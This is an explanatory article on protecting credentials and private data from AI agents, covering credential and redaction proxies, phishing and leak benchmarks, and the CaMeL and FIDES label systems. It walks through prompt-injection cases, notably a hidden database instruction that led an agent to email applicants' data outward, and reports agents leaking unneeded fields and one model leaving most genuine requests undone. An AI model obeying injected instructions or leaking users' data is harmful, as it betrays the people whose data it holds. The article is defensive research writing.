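The signing socket that Docker's sandboxes share for SSH has a similar problem. *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, explains that each SSH connection needs a network rule naming its address and port. But the rule doesn't tie a key to a specific server. If the developer permits both GitHub and her company's server, the agent can use her keys at either.

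Tracekit Box handles only web traffic, so an agent that needs a database must either receive the real password or go without database access. Corvic's study also doesn't include a test of OAuth refresh, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge. A team that adopts a proxy should expect a few real credentials to remain in the sandbox, and should give them the narrowest permissions and shortest lifetimes possible.

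### When the model chooses the destination

Without a proxy, the model has to decide whether a site should receive a password. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models do this. They invented 15 services, from banks to government offices, and gave the agents made-up passwords and personal details. The fake sites used eight tricks, such as a misspelled domain, a bare IP address or a certificate warning. Every site ran on the researchers' own machine, and they counted a leak only when an agent submitted the information.

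The benchmark has three settings:

- **Directed:** the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. Half of the 512 links are genuine.
- **Autonomous:** the agent sorts an inbox with access to all the user's accounts, and nobody asks it to log in. Half of the 256 cases contain a phishing message, and the rest contain a genuine request.
- **Recovery:** a phishing message concerns something the user really needs to do, such as pay a bill. The agent succeeds if it ignores the link, finds the official site and logs in there without leaking anything.

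All figures in the table are percentages. "Undone" is the share of genuine requests for which the agent submitted nothing.

| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: undone | Autonomous: leaked | Autonomous: undone | Recovery: succeeded | Recovery: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
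| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 | 27.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 | 5.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 8.2 | 42.6 |

When a user asked for a login, even the most careful model gave information to one in five fake sites. All seven models leaked less while sorting an inbox, but mainly because they did less overall. Opus 4.8 almost never leaked in that setting, but it left 88% of the genuine requests undone. In the recovery setting, it never leaked and never logged in. It escalated 722 of the 768 cases rather than ignoring them. Many users would prefer that to an agent that carries on alone, but escalating earns no credit on the benchmark.

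A large share of the leaks came from one trick, in which the hostname was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Between 81% and 94% of directed runs leaked in these cases, depending on the model. Some readers may not count this as sending a password to the wrong place. Without these cases, Sonnet 5's directed leak rate would fall from about 20% to 10%, and Opus 4.8's from 31% to 23%.

The models did much better when the researchers gave them the official domain and told them to compare it with the page's address. GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more genuine logins. Sonnet 5's fell from 31.2% to 12.5%. Each trick also makes up 12.5% of the phishing cases, so the unencrypted connections may explain most of the remaining leaks. Llama still leaked in 71.9% of cases.

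This is good evidence for not letting the model decide where to send a password. The comparison that helped most is a string match, which a proxy can run every time and which persuasive text can't affect. A proxy with the right hostname on its list would have withheld the password from a misspelled domain, whatever the model concluded about the page. It could also have refused unencrypted connections, which the models rarely did.

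But Ahmed and colleagues did not test a proxy, and their scenarios would be difficult for one to handle. The agents typed passwords into web forms, so the proxy would have to swap placeholders in the body of a request, which Tracekit Box doesn't allow. Somebody would also have to register each official domain in advance. After logging in to a fake site, agents often filled in a second page with identity and financial details, which a credential proxy doesn't normally hold.

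### Testing a binding

A useful test would be to approve a destination, change one thing and run the agent again. The connector settings stayed the same throughout Corvic's 16 probes, so a proxy with Docker's fault would probably have passed them all. Testers should change the kit, the hostname's address, the port and the account behind the key, one at a time, and restart the proxy between runs. They should also have an approved service redirect the agent elsewhere, repeat the key in its reply and issue a new token.

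Each test case should use a different decoy key, and the testers should run the servers that might receive it. Docker's logs are an example of why testers can't rely on the sender's own record. The tests also need permitted requests that must succeed, as in Corvic's study.

Operators can do some of this testing themselves. GitLab explains how customers can test its agents' sandbox with a job that prints evidence of what the sandbox permits. The job tests which sites an agent can reach, and a team could add a decoy key to test where keys can go. GitLab says that by default a job still runs if the sandbox can't start, with only a warning in its log, so the first thing to confirm is that the sandbox is on.

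Fuzzing can cover combinations of host, port, position and account that nobody thought to write down. The tests should check that a real key appears in an outgoing request only if all four match the owner's latest approval. Ghosh already tests parts of this for hosts and replies. Running the same suite against several vendors' proxies would show whether Docker's fault was unusual.

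## Can data the model works with be kept private?

A placeholder can stand in for a key because the agent never needs the key's actual value. Data is harder to protect because the agent often has to read it. If the developer's test fails for a single customer and she asks the agent to find out why, the agent has to read something about that customer. Whatever it reads goes into a prompt that is sent to the model's provider.

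Keeping data private can mean hiding it from the model and the company that runs it, or only from outsiders, and doing one doesn't guarantee the other. A hospital may want to hide its patients' names from the model and its provider, which engineers do by replacing the names before a message leaves. Or it may let the model read the whole record as long as nothing in it reaches anyone else. In that case, engineers control where each value can go.

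### A message with its values replaced

OVHcloud's *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy* describes Pookie, a proxy that the French cloud company built for its own engineers. It sits between a coding agent and the model provider. In the company's example, the agent reads a welcome note containing a new server's address and password:

| Stage | Text, shortened |
|---|---|
| The agent sends | The IP is 10.20.30.40, the password is v9wpAv59zX7VOIdNF2Qp |
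| The provider receives | The IP is [IP #1], the password is [SECRET #1] |
| The model replies | Connect to [IP #1] with the password [SECRET #1] |
| The agent receives | Connect to 10.20.30.40 with the password v9wpAv59zX7VOIdNF2Qp |

Pookie's developer previously cleaned such text with a find-and-replace script, which gave every private address the same tag, so the model couldn't tell two servers apart. Pookie gives each value its own placeholder, which stays the same for the whole session and shows the type of value it replaces, so the model can still reason about which server runs which software. Pookie blocks any message it can't check.

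Redacting at the proxy also keeps the values out of other records. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) notes that the application's logs receive the same placeholder text as the provider, which would help with gateways that store message bodies. But the proxy has to keep a record of which value belongs to which placeholder, and that record needs protection too.

### When the task depends on the hidden value

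Suppose the customer in the failing test is called O'Brien, and the program crashes because it mishandles the apostrophe. A proxy that redacts names would send the model "[NAME #1]", leaving it no way to find the cause. The model might suggest a wrong fix or report that the record looks normal.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a proxy that inserts realistic false values instead of placeholders. In the paper's tests, the false values preserved a message's meaning better than placeholders did, and the proxy added about 26 milliseconds per request. It wouldn't help with O'Brien unless the false surname also contained an apostrophe. False values can also mislead the model in ways that placeholders can't, for example if it calculates a customer's age from a made-up date of birth.

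A coding agent can also write a script that runs on the real record inside the sandbox and returns only the fact the model needs, such as whether the surname contains punctuation. But the model has to choose what to check without seeing the record, and debugging often means looking at data until something seems odd.

### What a detector misses

A redaction proxy protects only the values it recognises. Pookie searches for known patterns, such as email addresses and bank card numbers, and for strings that look random enough to be generated secrets, so it can miss a passphrase made of ordinary words. It recognises servers only after someone has configured their names and address ranges, and it doesn't yet try to find personal names or postal addresses. OVHcloud set it to hide too much rather than too little, and in one live demonstration it replaced a piece of code it had mistaken for a password.

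A support system already records which customer opened a ticket, so the redactor in *Redacting Personal Data* can search for that customer's details directly. It needs a language-processing tool only for people whose names it isn't given in advance, such as a colleague the customer mentions.

Published accuracy figures vary widely:

- *SurrogateShield* reports an F1 score of 98.87% on 1,124 queries. F1 combines the share of sensitive values that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.
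- *RedactionBench* (2026) tested many redaction tools on 200 documents. The best performers, advanced language models with access to tools, averaged 0.71 out of 1 on a score related to F1 that also considers how closely each redaction matches the sensitive text.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, and 0.71 doesn't mean that the models missed 29% of the private details. But SurrogateShield's designers evaluated it themselves, and short queries are probably easier than whole documents. A company should expect worse results on its own files than on a vendor's test set. The best method in *RedactionBench* also uses the kind of model the company may be trying to hide the data from, so the company would need to run that model itself.

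Even a perfect detector can leave a person identifiable. A ticket might describe the only heart surgeon in a small town, who was on leave in March after a skiing accident. Removing her name and telephone number wouldn't hide her from anyone who knows the town. No single phrase there is an identifier, so to hide her the proxy would have to remove most of the text, including details the agent may need.

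### Computing on encrypted values

*Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work with data it couldn't read. In one set of tasks, the agent encrypted a random string and asked the model to extract part of it. The agent then decrypted the result and compared it with the same part of the original.

This works only if encrypting part of a message gives the same result as taking that part of the encrypted message. For a message *m* and an encryption scheme *E*, the researchers write this requirement as:

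E(m[i…j]) = E(m)[i…j]

The requirement severely weakens the encryption. A part can be a single character, so each character must have the same substitute wherever it appears. Anyone with enough ordinary text encrypted this way can work out the substitutions by counting how often each substitute appears. The researchers used this kind of cipher and described it as a proof of concept.

Other tasks used homomorphic encryption, which allows a program to add or multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The model chose which numbers to combine and called a tool to do the arithmetic. Each model attempted 100 tasks of each type:

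| Task | Model | Success, encrypted | Success, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract part of a string | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% | 47% |
| Extract part of a string | GPT-4 Turbo | 55% | 57% |
| Add or multiply numbers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 99% |
| Add or multiply numbers | GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 94% |

Encryption made no clear difference to the string tasks, which the models often failed anyway. He et al. conclude that it doesn't substantially reduce an agent's usefulness, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's 14-point drop on arithmetic seems too large to support that conclusion. The models are also long out of date. The experiment still shows that a model can direct work on values it can't read, provided it knows in advance what to do with them, but it couldn't have found the apostrophe in O'Brien without reading the name.

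### How much agents pass on

Hiding data from the provider doesn't stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. Pookie replaces placeholders such as "[SECRET #1]" in the model's replies with the real values before the agent receives them. If a stranger's hidden instruction leads the model to request a public comment containing a password's placeholder, the agent posts the real password. OVHcloud acknowledges that Pookie trusts the AI tool and can't contain a rogue agent.

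Such attacks also affect commercial products. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

Agents also pass on too much data when nobody is attacking them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 office scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario typically included 29 private fields, of which the task needed about three. A scheduling agent, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared where it shouldn't.

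Each scenario ran once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. With two agents, 27.2% of the final answers leaked something, compared with 43.2% with one. But 68.8% of the two-agent runs leaked private fields in messages between the agents, which someone who checked only the final answer wouldn't see. The rate ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

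Messages between the agents leaked private data about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with a strong one (66.3%). The leaks seem to have come from the models' tendency to be helpful. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, the agents also put unnecessary private data into tool-call arguments in 62% to 86% of cases.

Data leaked in a message between two agents on the same machine may never reach an outsider, whereas a tool call may send data straight to another company. The models are also old, so current ones may behave differently.

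El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that masked unneeded fields in the agents' messages and shared memory. Across 120 scenarios, leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The drop in completed tasks was small, but the interceptor used a list that experts had already made of the fields each scenario needed. Real interceptors don't have such a list.

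Without such a list, an interceptor has to recognise private information in ordinary sentences. Models often rephrase it, for example by writing that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. Pattern matching found only 18% of the leaks in a test set of 1,000 message segments. A small language model acting as a judge found 93%, but it also flagged about 6% of harmless segments. Aegis compares tool calls with patterns from known attacks, and an ordinary sentence about diabetes would not match them.

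### Labels that follow a value

A system can avoid this guesswork by recording where each value came from and who may read it, then checking this information whenever the agent tries to send the value or anything derived from it. Rephrasing doesn't help an attacker, because a summary of a medical record keeps the record's restrictions.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps these records outside the model's context. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

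1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program with no language model in it, starts running the plan. It stores the channel's messages in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
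4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a stranger posts an instruction in the channel: send him the company's files. The planning model never receives it, so the plan doesn't change. The second model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a value. At worst, it returns the stranger's address instead of Bob's.

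A policy can stop that by allowing only recipients from trusted sources. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would also block the legitimate message. The user would have to supply the address or approve the call.

Many agents have no such separation. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. An agent like that depends on its model to ignore hostile instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 advanced models obeyed such instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

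### How FIDES decides what a tool may receive

FIDES, a Microsoft system, labels data without requiring the model to plan the whole job in advance. It gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

Combining data combines the labels. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a customer record, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The summary counts as untrusted if either document does. When the agent tries to send something, FIDES can enforce two rules:

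- A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is everyone who can read the email or chat channel, the rule is R ⊆ S.

Any text in a language model's context can influence its next choice, so FIDES has to treat that choice as influenced by all of it. One untrusted email could therefore block every important action for the rest of the job. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email outside the context and gives the model only a reference, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can call a tool to send "#read_emails_0" to a colleague. FIDES then retrieves the email, checks its labels and either passes the text to the tool or blocks the call.

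An agent's next step sometimes depends on what an email contains. FIDES can give the email to a second model that has no tools and restrict its answer to yes or no. If the question is whether the email requests a meeting, a hostile sender can influence the answer but can't use it to pass the agent an instruction. The second model can then extract the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading it.

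Neither CaMeL nor FIDES hides the data from every model, because the second model has to read it. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't observe what the agent sends to its models. A hospital that doesn't trust the provider would have to run the second model on its own machines, or redact the record first and accept the losses described above.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of ordinary tasks and hidden instructions also used to test AgentCap. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. With the label checks on, the researchers' manual review found no successful attacks.

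The ordinary agent also resisted every attack when the researchers added the label checks to it. Its problem was that it could then do much less work. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
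| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Storing data behind references recovered some of the lost work, except in the travel tasks. There, the policies already permitted most of the necessary calls, and GPT-4o had trouble using the references correctly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models may therefore recover some of the lost work, but they can't recover tasks that the policy is supposed to block, such as reading a file and making whatever payment is described in it.

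The perfect security score warrants some caution because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company that labels its own data doesn't know where the next attack will come from. The researchers also hid values in these tests only when the source was untrusted, so the results measure resistance to hostile instructions much better than they measure secrecy.

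Estimates of CaMeL's cost disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests were less favourable:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with its policies switched on.

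Both papers promote systems that compete with CaMeL, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code for its test. Even so, a team considering CaMeL should test it on its own work before relying on the original figures.

The extra model calls also cost money, because providers charge by the token (a piece of text). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a design based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens, while one based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version used so many because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

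### Labels lost between two agents

Labels protect a value only while every program that handles it keeps them attached. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, a coordinator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the message.

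The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator stored the instruction as untrusted data and followed their original plans. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

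The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool. They tested this with five models, each facing 949 attacks:

| | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

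Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, which suggests that the attacks are too weak to challenge the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt might still succeed.

On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without policies on where data could go, and such policies would presumably have blocked more tasks.

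### Lampson's confinement problem

Even if the labels work perfectly, an agent's choice of action can reveal something about the data it has read. Suppose an agent reads a confidential medical record and then books either a heart specialist or a skin specialist through a public calendar. Neither booking copies text from the record, but anyone who reads the calendar learns something about the patient.

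Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem, which is how to run a program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. Blocking the program's messages isn't enough, because others may be able to observe its effects on resources they share with it.

FIDES deliberately leaves this route open. Costa and colleagues explain that closing it would essentially bar the agent from doing anything an outsider could observe after it had read anything secret. CaMeL has a similar gap because untrusted data can still determine which branch of an approved plan the interpreter follows.

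Nobody can reduce this leak to zero while the agent remains useful, but an operator can calculate an upper limit. If an agent chooses among *N* permitted requests, and an observer learns only which one it chose, that choice carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Sixteen choices carry at most 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16. Over *k* requests, the limit is:

k × log₂ N bits

An agent that chooses among 16 possible requests can reveal up to four bits with each choice. Making no request counts as one of the 16 options if an observer would notice. A nine-digit identity number contains about 30 bits, so eight choices could reveal all of it. An agent limited to 30 such choices an hour could leak at most 120 bits an hour, and would need nearly 28 days to leak a 10-kilobyte source file.

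The calculation helps an operator set a rate limit only if the requests are fixed. A comment field that accepts 1,000 bytes of free text can carry 8,000 bits, so ten comments could leak the same file. Observers may also learn from the timing of requests, which the formula doesn't include. A rate limit that protects a large file does little to protect a diagnosis, which may be a single yes or no.

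### How much privacy useful work allows

Whether data can be kept private from the model probably depends on how often the agent has to read it before choosing its next step. For example, an agent can forward three emails without reading them, but it has to read the error to fix a failing test. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether they required this kind of reading. They found that 5% of the office tasks did, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

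Neither AgentDojo nor AgentLeak tests that kind of coding work. A more useful experiment would take a few hundred real bug reports, plant fictitious customer records in the projects, and run the same agents under four levels of protection: with access to everything, with direct identifiers removed, with all customer values replaced, and with only references to the data. The researchers would need to write the labels and policies before choosing the tasks, so that they couldn't fit them to the tasks.

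For each level, the researchers would measure how many bugs the agent fixed. They would also ask people using ordinary public information to identify the customers from what the provider received. A separate team, with enough time to learn from each failure, would try to extract the records through the permitted requests. The researchers would then compare the amount extracted with the formula's limit.

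If agents fixed nearly as many bugs without the customers' details, developers would have little reason to send those details to a provider. If they fixed far fewer, the researchers could examine which hidden values had mattered. For some bugs, as with O'Brien's apostrophe, the agent might have needed only one harmless fact about the hidden value. For others it might have needed the whole record, and a company would then have to decide whether to trust the provider, run a model on its own machines or leave the job to a person.
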